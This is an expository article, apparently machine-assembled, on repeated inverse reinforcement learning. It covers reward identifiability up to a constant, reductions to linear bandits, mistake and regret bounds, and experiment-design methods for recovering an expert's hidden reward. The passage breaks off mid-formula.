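# Learning a Reward from a Sequence of Expert Tasks: Ellipsoid and Linear-Bandit Methods and Their Lower Bounds

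## Why one task cannot reveal an expert's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a decision-maker's reward, a numerical score for the situations it gets into, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines to copy skilled performers and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to recover utilities from choices.

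In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that acts on behalf of an expert in a sequence of tasks and tries to infer the reward that the expert carries from one task to the next. The expert may be a person or another system, as long as its behaviour is optimal for that reward. They use a sequence because a single task leaves the reward badly underdetermined, however closely the learner watches it.

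### Behaviour as shares of time

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a finite set of actions. A starting distribution μ gives the chance of beginning in each state. Transition probabilities P give the chance of moving to each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward vector Y assigns a number to every state. The environment is everything in this model except the reward.

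A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and since the process runs for ever, later rewards have to count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, does this: each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. Amin and colleagues define the value of a policy as

$$V^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,Y(s_t)\Big],$$

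where s_t is the state at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the value is a weighted average of rewards. The sum begins at t = 1 because the reward arrives after the first move; the starting state earns nothing by itself.

Now group the terms of this sum by state instead of by time. The total weight that falls on state s is the policy's state occupancy there,

$$\eta^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s)\Big],$$

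which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s. The shares add up to one over all states, and the value becomes an inner product:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_s Y(s)\,\eta^{\pi}(s) = Y^{\top}\eta^{\pi}.$$

So choosing a policy amounts to choosing a vector of time shares, and the reward only supplies the weights on that vector. Nearly all the later theory depends on this identity, including the step that replaces tasks with choices among feature vectors.

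A small example shows it at work. An agent starts in a hall. One action takes it straight to an office, where it stays. The other takes it to a café, from which every action leads to the office. With γ = 0.9 the two policies have these occupancies:

| Policy | Hall | Café | Office | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 0 | 0 | 1 | Y(office) |
| By way of the café | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 Y(café) + 0.9 Y(office) |

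### One demonstration, many rewards

Suppose the expert goes through the café. Comparing the two values, the learner can conclude only that Y(café) is at least Y(office). With rewards listed in the order hall, café, office, the vector (0, 1, 0) explains the detour. So do (7, 3, −2) and (0, 1, 0.99), though under the latter the expert barely prefers the café to the office. The vector (0, 0, 0) also explains it, since an agent with no preferences may do anything.

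The choice among these rewards does not matter for repeating the same task, since the learner can copy the detour, but it matters once the building changes. If the agent must choose between staying in the hall and moving to the café for good, an expert with reward (0, 1, 0) moves and an expert with (7, 3, −2) stays. Cao and colleagues connect this to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which decision rules fitted under one regime stop holding when the regime changes. A forecast for changed conditions therefore needs the actual reward, not just one that fits the expert's behavior.

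Larger tasks give more inequalities of the same kind. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy π is optimal, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as

$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}\,Y \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Here P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π is the matrix under the expert's choices. Each row is the condition that, in one state, following the expert is at least as good as taking action a once and then following the expert. The rewards that satisfy all these conditions form a convex region with flat sides, which always contains the zero vector.

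Early methods used a rule of thumb to pick one reward from this region. Ng and Russell's rule favours the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Other methods aimed to imitate the expert rather than recover the reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that, when the reward is linear in known features of the states, matching the expert's discounted feature totals is enough for imitation but does not identify the reward.

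Amin and Singh measured how poorly the rule of thumb can perform. The learner had to estimate the rewards in a 10 × 10 maze, which were 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere, from the expert's complete policy in a single maze. They tried a hundred random mazes with ten settings of the rule's tuning parameter and kept the best result. Even then, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. Guessing 5 for every square, without observing the expert, would have given a largest error of exactly 5.

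### Two sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh sort the different problems in these examples by whether more observation could help. Some pairs of rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment. For instance, adding 2 to every state's reward turns (0, 1, 0) into (2, 3, 2), and the expert receives the extra 2 whatever it does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, meaning that the two vectors represent the same preferences. They also put the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, in this category.

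Other pairs happen to agree in the task at hand. This is experimental unidentifiability, and further tasks can remove it. In Amin and Singh's illustration, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behavior in the first layout of walls fits both explanations. A second layout shows that y attracts the agent, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, which puts the two rewards on a common scale.

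*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. By this test, the gap between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.99) is harmless if the learner will only ever face the café task, but harmful otherwise. The added constant is harmless for choosing a policy in any task.

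### When two rewards count as the same

In the repeated problem, each task has its own reward R, which Amin and Singh's first paper did not include. The learner knows R, and the expert maximises the sum of R and its own hidden reward. Two hidden rewards θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and every task reward R, the same policies are optimal for R + θ and R + θ′. The learner cannot distinguish such a pair from the expert's behaviour, whatever the tasks, so it can identify the hidden reward only up to equivalence.

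Amin and colleagues prove that θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if and only if they differ by the same constant c in every state.

One direction follows from the occupancy identity. If θ = θ′ + c in every state, then the value of any policy under R + θ is its value under R + θ′ plus c times the sum of its time shares. That sum is one for every policy, so every value shifts by c and the ranking of policies does not change.

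For the other direction, suppose the difference θ − θ′ is not constant. Then it is smaller at some state i than at some other state j. Choose the task reward R = −θ′. Under R + θ′ every state has reward zero, so every policy is optimal. Under R + θ each state has reward θ − θ′, which is higher at j than at i. Now consider an environment where one action in i stays there, another leads to j, and no action leaves j. Staying in i forever is optimal under R + θ′ but suboptimal under R + θ, so the sets of optimal policies differ.

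However, an expert with reward θ′ is indifferent in this task and might move to j by chance, so a single demonstration could still fail to distinguish the two rewards. A slightly different task reward R avoids this problem. It satisfies R(i) − R(j) = −(a + b)/2, where a = θ(i) − θ(j), b = θ′(i) − θ′(j), and a < b. In the same environment, an expert with reward θ now strictly prefers j and an expert with reward θ′ strictly prefers i, so one demonstration distinguishes the two rewards.

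Since only the additive constant cannot be determined, Amin and colleagues fix it by convention, setting the hidden reward of a reference state to zero. This leaves one unknown number for each of the other states.

Without a known task reward, the learner also cannot determine the reward's scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive number α multiplies every policy's value by α, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh, who use no task rewards, therefore treat (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as equivalent. They prove that two rewards are equivalent in their setting exactly when they coincide after each is shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1. No number of environments can rule out the zero reward in that setting, and their definition of successful identification does not require the learner to identify the expert's true reward when it is constant.

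A known task reward fixes both defects because its scale does not change with that of the hidden reward. Take the hidden rewards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 10, 0), and add a task reward of 5 for the office. An expert with the smaller café reward now goes straight to the office, while one with the larger still detours to the café. An expert with a constant hidden reward maximises the task reward, so observing the detour also rules out a constant hidden reward. This works only if the expert adds the task reward to the hidden reward without rescaling it. If the expert multiplied it by an unknown positive weight w, then θ + wR would rank policies just as θ/w + R does, and the scale of θ could again not be determined.

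### How far the result depends on the model

The result that only a constant remains undetermined depends on two features of the set-up. One is that the process never ends, so no policy can collect a constant reward for longer than another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, warns that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the agent can end the task early, adding 1 to the reward in every state gives it an incentive to continue for longer.

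The rewards also attach to states. For rewards that attach to moves between states, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding the difference in a potential, an arbitrary function of the states, to the reward for each move does not change the optimal policies. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential, but loses that gain later.

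Much of the later literature assumes an expert that picks every action with some probability, and better actions more often, according to an exact exponential formula. Such an expert reveals far more than a deterministic one because the probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another, but its behaviour in one environment still does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues show this by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward on state-action pairs has nk entries, and the observed probabilities fix n(k − 1) of them, leaving n free. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the free part is exactly a potential. If the reward is known to depend only on the state, one environment can determine it up to a constant, but only when the transition probabilities satisfy a further condition.

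Observing the expert in more environments can help, depending on how the environments differ. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1. It also shows that no number of environments suffices if part of the state, such as the weather, always evolves independently of the agent's actions. A reward that depends only on the weather then never affects the expert's choices, so those choices can't reveal it. Amin and his co-authors, whose two papers Rolland and colleagues credit as the first to study identifiability, avoid this problem in their proof only because they allow every conceivable environment, including ones where the agent controls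 the weather.

### The repeated problem

Amin and colleagues motivate the split between hidden and task reward with a self-driving car. The task reward might reward the car for completing a parallel park, which is easy to specify, but would not cover leaving room for its neighbours to get out. The hidden reward θ* encodes such principles of good driving, which stay the same from one trip to the next and are hard to write down. The paper proposes this split as one way to tackle misspecified rewards in AI systems, with the designer supplying the easily stated part and the learner inferring the rest.

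All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor, but they may differ in starting distribution, transition probabilities and task reward R. The learner knows all of these. The expert cannot state θ*, but it can judge the learner's behaviour and demonstrate its own. A demonstration is the state occupancy of an optimal policy for θ* + R. Amin and colleagues ask for the occupancy instead of the full policy because an expert cannot realistically show what it would do in states it never reaches.

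They study three versions, which differ in who controls the tasks:

- The learner chooses both the environment and the task reward. It can then design each task as an experiment, and the aim is to identify θ* to a stated accuracy from few demonstrations.
- The tasks come from outside, possibly from an adversary. Identification is out of reach in general, since the adversary could repeat the café task for ever with a task reward of zero. But in that case the learner only has to copy the first demonstration. The aim becomes to behave well, and to need few corrections along the way.
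- The environment stays fixed and the learner chooses only the task reward. What it can learn depends on how much the available occupancies vary. In the café task both policies spend no counted time in the hall, so no task reward will ever bring out the hidden reward of the hall.

### Mistakes and tolerance

When tasks come from outside, the learner proposes a policy for each one and the expert judges it. The learner's loss in task t is the value of the expert's policy minus the value of the learner's, both under the expert's full reward. By the occupancy identity this is

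$$l_t = (\theta_* + R_t)^{\top}(\eta^{\text{expert}}_t - \eta^{\text{learner}}_t).$$

The learner makes a mistake if the loss exceeds a tolerance ε, fixed in advance, and the expert gives a demonstration only when this happens. Amin and colleagues defend this demand on the expert by noting that the expert only has to say whether the policy was acceptable, not how far it fell short. They also argue that a shortfall the expert fails to notice arguably should not count as a mistake. This argument is reasonable for matters of taste, but harder to accept when the expert overlooks a real danger.

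The tolerance ε also determines which demonstrations the learner sees. In the café task with hidden reward (0, 1, 0) and no task reward, going straight to the office earns 0.1 less reward than the detour. With ε = 0.05, this counts as a mistake, and the expert demonstrates the detour. With ε = 0.2, it doesn't, so the learner can walk past the café in every task, losing 0.1 each time, without ever being corrected.

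## Turning tasks into choices among feature vectors

A policy's value depends on the environment only through its state occupancy, so a learner that knows which occupancies a task allows doesn't need the transition probabilities. The task becomes a set of vectors, from which the expert picks the one whose inner product with θ* + R is largest. Amin and colleagues prove their main results for this simpler problem, which they call the linear bandit setting.

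In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The problem is linear if each action has a known feature vector, a list of d numbers, and its payoff is the inner product of that vector with an unknown one. In the 2017 version, a task consists of K feature vectors x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴷ⁾ and a task reward R, all known to the learner. Action i has value (θ* + R)ᵀx⁽ⁱ⁾. If the learner plays a and the expert would have played a*, the loss is the value of a* minus the value of a, as before.

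When the actions are policies, K can be enormous. A 10 × 10 maze with four moves per square has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. The mistake bound of Amin and colleagues depends on d and not on K, so a large K does not weaken it. The learner doesn't have to list every policy either, because it can find the best one for a given reward by ordinary planning. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the same shortcut for a navigation service, where a shortest-path routine finds the best route for any given set of preferences without going through all the routes.

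### Converting a decision process

The hall, café and office example again has γ = 0.9 and the agent starting in the hall, but now there are two actions in every room. Waiting keeps the agent where it is. Moving takes it from the hall to the café and from the café to the office, which it can't leave. Two actions in three states make eight policies, but these have only three different occupancies.

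Let the office be the reference state, whose hidden reward is zero by convention. The hidden reward is −0.2 in the hall and 0.6 in the café, and the task reward is 0.5 in the office and zero elsewhere. Because the time shares add up to one, the share of the reference state is one minus all the others, and the value of a policy under Y = θ* + R becomes

$$Y^{\top}\eta = Y(s_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_{s \neq s_{\text{ref}}} \big(Y(s) - Y(s_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\eta(s).$$

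The term in front of the sum is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is chosen. The conversion therefore deletes the reference state from the hidden reward and from every occupancy, and subtracts R(s_ref) from the task reward of each remaining state. In this example, the hidden reward becomes (−0.2, 0.6), the task reward becomes (−0.5, −0.5), and d is 2, one less than the number of states.

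| Policy | Occupancy (hall, café, office) | Feature vector | Value in the process | Value in the bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Move to the café and wait | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Move on to the office | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Every value drops by 0.5, the task reward of the office, so the losses don't change. In both versions, moving on to the office is worth 0.09 less than waiting in the café.

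Amin and colleagues note that keeping all the states, so that d equals the number of states, would also preserve the losses. But the hidden reward would still contain the additive constant that no demonstration can reveal.

### Features instead of states

One unknown number per state is too many for most realistic tasks. A common alternative describes each state s by d features φ(s), such as noise level or distance from pedestrians, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The hidden reward is then the list of weights, and a policy's feature vector is the discounted average of the features it encounters:

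$$x^{\pi} = \frac{1-\gamma}{d}\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{h-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_h)\big].$$

The dimension d is now the number of features, so a town with a million positions and five features gives a five-dimensional problem. The features of a state may also change from task to task, so what the learner finds out about the weights in one town carries over to another. This approach relies on the assumption that the features cover everything the expert cares about. If the expert also dislikes steep hills and no feature measures slope, there may be no set of weights that fits its choices.

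Dividing by d keeps the sum of absolute values in each feature vector at or below 1 when every feature lies between −1 and 1. It also divides every loss by d, so the bandit algorithm has to run with tolerance ε/d to achieve a tolerance of ε in the original task. This raises the 2017 mistake bound only slightly, because the tolerance appears there only inside a logarithm.

### What the expert's choice reveals

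Suppose that the tolerance is 0.05 and the learner moves on to the office. Its loss of 0.09 counts as a mistake, and the expert demonstrates waiting in the café. The learner can conclude that the feature vector (0, 1) is at least as good as (0, 0.1), which means

$$0.9\,\big(\theta_*(\text{café}) - 0.5\big) \ge 0,$$

so the hidden reward of the café is at least 0.5. Since the learner also knows that its loss exceeded 0.05, it can raise this to about 0.556. And the café must be at least as rewarding as the hall, or the expert would have waited there. But the learner does not find out that the café's reward is 0.6 or that its own loss was 0.09. A café reward of 0.9 would have led to the same demonstration.

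The same reasoning works on any menu. For each action a that the expert passed over,

$$\theta_*^{\top}(x^{a^*} - x^{a}) \ge R^{\top}(x^{a} - x^{a^*}),$$

and the learner can compute everything in this inequality except θ*. Each comparison therefore confines the hidden reward to one side of a known flat boundary.

An ordinary linear bandit gives different feedback. After moving on to the office, the learner would receive a noisy reading of 0.51, the value of the action it played, and no information about the other two actions. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced the well-known LinUCB algorithm for this kind of feedback. The application was choosing news articles for Yahoo's front page, where the algorithm observes a reward only for the article it shows, 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.

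For each article LinUCB keeps a matrix A, built from the feature vectors of past showings, and a vector b, the sum of those feature vectors weighted by the payoffs they earned. A regularised least-squares fit gives the estimate θ̂ = A⁻¹b, and the algorithm shows the article with the highest score

$$x^{\top}\hat\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}.$$

The square root measures how poorly past showings have covered the features x, and α sets its weight, so an article whose estimated value is more uncertain gets a larger bonus. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a more general version, in which the learner forms a region that contains the unknown vector with high probability and scores each action by the highest value that any vector in the region would give it.

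In the repeated problem, a learner could still compute A, but it has no payoffs from which to build b. Gollapudi and colleagues make this point about LinUCB and a related method, LinRel, which both need estimates of the value of the action played. Using 1 as the payoff when the learner's action matches the expert's and 0 otherwise does not solve the problem. The regression assumes that an action's payoff depends only on its own features, but whether an action is the best one also depends on the other available actions.

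The bonus would also lose much of its purpose. It rewards trying an action in order to find out what it pays, and here the expert reveals the same best action whichever one the learner tried. (In the 2017 protocol the expert does so only after a mistake, so a learner could provoke a demonstration by acting badly, but that adds to the very count it is trying to keep low.)

Worst-case guarantees are better when the learner sees the expert's choices than when it sees noisy reward values. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, compare the two kinds of feedback by regret, the total loss over T tasks. No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than d√T from noisy values, but their algorithm, which learns from the expert's choices, keeps regret to the order of d ln T, and later algorithms stop it from growing with T at all. One exact comparison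 with the best action can be more informative than many noisy readings of a mediocre one, though this advantage depends on the expert choosing the best action.

### From bandits back to decision processes

Upper bounds for bandits also hold for decision processes, because an algorithm that makes few mistakes on every sequence of menus makes few on the menus that come from decision processes. A lower bound does not necessarily transfer. It shows that some sequence of menus forces many mistakes on every learner, but those menus might contain vectors that no policy can have as its occupancy, such as one with a negative entry. A learner that faces only decision processes might then make fewer mistakes than the bound states.

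Amin and colleagues close this gap with a reverse conversion. They show that if every feature vector in a bandit task has non-negative entries that add up to at most 1, then some decision process with d + 1 states and K actions produces exactly that menu. The agent starts in the reference state, and each of the other d states traps it for good. So the only choice that matters is the action in the reference state. For an action with feature vector x, whose entries add up to m, the agent stays put at each step with probability

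$$p = \frac{1-m}{1-\gamma m}$$

and moves to state j with probability (1 − γ)x(j)/(1 − γm). These probabilities add up to one. The discounted share of time in the reference state is then

$$(1-\gamma)(p + \gamma p^2 + \gamma^2 p^3 + \cdots) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,p}{1-\gamma p} = 1 - m,$$

and the other states divide the remaining share m in proportion to the entries of x, which makes the occupancy of state j equal to x(j).

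With γ = 0.9 and x = (0.3, 0.2), for example, the agent stays in the reference state with probability 50/55 and moves to the two other states with probabilities 3/55 and 2/55. It leaves slowly, but because it never returns, it spends half of its discounted time outside the reference state.

Each menu in the 2017 lower bound on mistakes has two actions, one whose feature vector is all zeros and one whose feature vector has a single 1 in some coordinate j. Both vectors satisfy the conditions, and the construction turns the menu into a choice between staying in the starting state forever and moving to state j and staying there. The lower bound therefore also holds for decision processes, even those with only two actions.

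### Cubes and balls

Doubling the hidden reward doubles every loss, so a bound on the loss means little without limits on the size of the rewards and features. Amin and colleagues let each coordinate of the hidden reward lie between −1 and 1, so the possible rewards form a cube, and they require the absolute values in each feature vector to add up to at most 1. This suits decision processes, because their features are shares of time, which add up to 1.

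Most of the papers on regret use Euclidean length instead. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, places the hidden reward and all the actions in the unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. Under either convention the hidden reward adds at most 1 to the value of any action, but the two are not interchangeable, because a reward vector in the cube can be as long as √d, the length of (1, 1, …, 1).

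Dividing the hidden reward by √d lets us apply a result for the ball to a problem in the cube. The scaled reward lies in the ball, and the expert's choices stay the same as long as we divide any task reward by √d too. The feature vectors can stay as they are, because a vector whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1 also has length at most 1. The result for the ball bounds the loss under the scaled reward, and the loss under the original reward is √d times as large.

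Gupta and colleagues bound the regret in the ball by (51/4)√d, regardless of the number of tasks. In the cube, this becomes (51/4)d. For a process with 101 states, so that d = 100, the bound rises from 127.5 to 1,275. The conversion assumes that the expert shows its choice after every task, as it does in their protocol. Their protocol has no task reward, but the argument still holds if a task reward R is added. The learner then picks the best action under its estimate plus R, and the expert picks the best under θ* plus R. Subtracting one optimality condition from the other cancels R, and their algorithm uses only the inequality that remains between θ* and the estimate.

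Bounds on the number of mistakes change much less. A loss of ε in the cube corresponds to ε/√d in the ball, so it is enough to tighten the tolerance by a factor of √d. This adds a term of order log d to a bound that depends on log(1/ε).

Going through the ball always gives a valid bound, but the bound can be loose. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) shows that one algorithm's regret is at most of order d in the ball, and more generally grows with the radius of the reward set times the diameter of the menus. Setting the radius to √d gives d√d for the cube, whereas applying the paper's general theorem directly to the cube gives order d. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) also avoids going through the ball. Its bound multiplies the diameter of the menus by a measure of the reward set's width. For the cube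 this width is of order d, which agrees with the converted bound of Gupta and colleagues.

Lower bounds must also be compared at the same scale. Dewasurendra proves that every learner can suffer an expected regret of at least d/2, but the hidden reward in that proof has coordinates of 1 or −1 and so has length √d. Shrinking it to fit the unit ball reduces the bound to √d/2, as Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, which is consistent with an upper bound of order √d. Sakaue and colleagues also report a lower bound of order d. Their hidden reward fits in the ball, but their actions grow with the dimension, reaching a length of B√d/4, where B is a bound on how much two rewards can disagree about the difference between two actions. The regret is then at least Bd/4. Actions of length 1 require B = 4/√d, which makes the lower bound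 √d.

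## Identifying the reward when the learner can choose the tasks

The learner has the most power when it sets both the environment and the task reward. Amin and colleagues prove that it can then use binary search to find every coordinate of the hidden reward to within ε from on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations.

### Binary search by task reward

The learner designs one environment and uses it for all the tasks. No action leaves the reference state, whose hidden reward is zero by convention. In every other state, one action keeps the expert where it is and another takes it to the reference state. The expert starts in one of these other states, chosen uniformly at random. Between tasks, the learner changes only the task reward R, which is always zero in the reference state.

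An expert that starts in state s and stays there earns θ*(s) + R(s) at every step, and one that leaves earns nothing. So the expert stays if the sum is positive, leaves if it is negative, and may do either if it is zero. The learner infers this decision from the state occupancy, which is counted only after the expert's first move. Since no other state leads to s, an expert that leaves at once has zero occupancy in s. One that stays has an occupancy of 1/d, where d is the number of states other than the reference state. Zero occupancy therefore means that θ*(s) is at most −R(s), and positive occupancy means that it is at least −R(s).

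The learner can put this threshold wherever it likes. It starts at 0, the middle of the range from −1 to 1, and afterwards always picks the middle of the interval that remains. Take the hidden rewards from the earlier example, 0.6 for the café and −0.2 for the hall, with the office as the reference state. Both searches run in the same tasks (figures rounded to three decimals):

| Task | R(café) | Expert in café | Interval for café | R(hall) | Expert in hall | Interval for hall |
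|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | stays | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | −0.75 | leaves | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | stays | −0.25 to 0 |
| 4 | −0.625 | leaves | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 | leaves | −0.25 to −0.125 |
| 5 | −0.563 | stays | 0.563 to 0.625 | 0.188 | leaves | −0.25 to −0.188 |
| 6 | −0.594 | stays | 0.594 to 0.625 | 0.219 | stays | −0.219 to −0.188 |
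| 7 | −0.609 | leaves | 0.594 to 0.609 | 0.203 | stays | −0.203 to −0.188 |

After k tasks, each interval has length 2/2ᵏ, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/2ᵏ. This bound is about 0.016 after six tasks and 0.008 after seven, so it takes seven tasks to guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. The estimates after seven tasks are 0.602 and −0.195.

A building with a hundred more rooms would also take seven tasks, because each demonstration gives the learner one yes-or-no answer for every room. With two actions per state, no other method can do much better. There are at most 2^(d+1) policies on d + 1 states, so T demonstrations can separate at most 2^((d+1)T) cases, while the learner needs at least (1/ε)^d different estimates to cover the cube of possible rewards. T must therefore be at least

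$$\frac{d}{d+1}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 6.6 for d = 100 and ε = 0.01.

If every coordinate of the estimated reward is within ε of the true reward, then in any later task the policy that is best under the estimate loses at most 2ε under the true reward, because the absolute differences between two state occupancies sum to at most 2.

The expert has to show more than the count of seven suggests. With 100 rooms besides the reference state, seven demonstrations contain 700 decisions, and a single trajectory would reveal only one of them. The decisions also become harder to get right. In the hall in task 7, staying beats leaving by only 0.003 per step. A mistake there does little damage, but later correct answers can't repair one made in task 1. If the expert mistakenly left the café in that task, the learner would search between −1 and 0, and every correct answer after that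 would push its estimate up towards 0 without ever reaching 0.6.

### Changing only the environment

Amin and Singh had already solved a version without task rewards, in which the learner controls only the transition probabilities. The learner tries to recover the reward, shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has no known reward to compare the hidden one with, so it first looks for the worst and best states and uses their rewards as 0 and 1.

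The learner finds the best state by a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and designs the task so that, in each pair, one action keeps the expert where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The expert settles in whichever of the two it prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so a process with 100 states needs seven experiments. A second tournament finds the worst state.

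The learner then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state s, the expert can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, the gamble has value 1 − α, so R(s) is at least 1 − α if the expert stays and at most 1 − α if it gambles. A binary search on α, run in all these states at once, finds the α at which the expert is indifferent in each. With the hidden rewards above, the hall is worst and the café is best, and an expert in the office gambles whenever α is below 0.75. The learner correctly concludes that the office lies a quarter of the way up from the hall to the café, but it cannot find out that the café's reward is 0.8 higher than the hall's.

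The number of experiments is of order log(d/ε), where d is now the total number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the two tournaments take 14 experiments and the gambles take six. The tournaments could share experiments, since only the losers of the first round can be the worst state, and this would reduce the total from 20 to 13. The method fails if the expert's reward is constant, but Amin and Singh's definition of identification does not require success in that case.

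### Greedy choice from a limited set

Few experimenters can move an agent from any state to any other, so Amin and Singh also study a learner that must choose its environments from a given collection, such as the mazes it can build by placing walls. The environments in the collection may not be enough to determine the reward, so the learner instead tries to shrink the uncertainty set as much as possible with few experiments.

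For each available environment, the greedy rule computes how much of the uncertainty set's volume would be cut away under every reward still in the set and every policy optimal for that reward. It then picks the environment whose smallest cut removes the most volume.

The analysis uses submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. A given observation removes no more volume late in the sequence than it would have removed earlier, since part of what it contradicts may already be gone. Let OPT_m be the largest volume that any strategy can be sure of removing with m experiments. As long as the greedy rule falls short of this, its next choice closes at least 1/m of the gap, so after B experiments at most a fraction e^(−B/m) remains. It comes within ε of OPT_m after

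$$B = m\,\ln\frac{\mathrm{OPT}_m}{\varepsilon}$$

experiments. Getting to 99 per cent of what the best strategy guarantees takes 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy uses.

But volume is a poor measure of accuracy when there are many unknowns. In 100 dimensions, shortening every side of a cube by 4.5 per cent removes 99 per cent of its volume but leaves the learner almost as uncertain about each coordinate as before. Suppose we want the greedy rule to leave at most as much extra volume as a cube with sides a tenth of the original length. The logarithm is then about 230, so the guarantee is only that the greedy rule needs at most about 230 times as many experiments as the best strategy. We therefore learn little from the theorem about how fast the estimates improve in a large maze.

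Amin and Singh tested that directly in an experiment modelled on behavioural psychology, with the agent as a mouse in a cage and the rewards as food pellets and shiny objects. They used the grid and rewards from their single-maze test, with a discount factor of 0.8. The experimenter could only add walls. After each round, the learner chose a reward from the uncertainty set using a version of Ng and Russell's margin rule that accounts for all the mazes so far.

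They compared the greedy rule with two ways of drawing mazes at random. One placed each wall with probability one half. The other first drew a separate wall density for each row and column, which gave more varied mazes. Computing the exact greedy choice took too much computation, so they approximated it by sampling ten candidate mazes per round and 1,000 rewards from the uncertainty set.

Over 20 simulations, the largest error on any square after 25 rounds averaged 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of the random methods. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 rounds. The difference matters in this maze because an error close to 1 is as large as the gap between a square with reward 1 and an empty one. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes no longer provided new information. Even the greedy rule was limited by being able to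 change only the walls. With full control of the transitions, 20 experiments would have brought the error below 0.1.

### Querying single states

Sometimes the environment is fixed and the learner can only choose which states to ask the expert about. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) lets the learner pick a state and ask the expert for the right action there. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a weight, and allows for errors in the expert's answers. If the assumed error rate is 10 per cent, for example, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.9 when the expert's action is optimal under that reward and by 0.1 when it isn't.

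With many actions and arbitrary candidates, there may be no state that splits the candidates evenly for an ordinary binary search to ask about. The generalised search instead looks for the state where the weighted vote is least decisive. If the vote is fairly decisive everywhere, it looks for two neighbouring states with different winning actions and asks about one of them at random. Two states are neighbours if only one candidate recommends different actions in them, so nearly all the candidates must be wrong about one of the two.

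If chains of such neighbours connect all the states, the probability of naming the wrong candidate after t questions is at most

$$|H|\,(1-\rho)^t,$$

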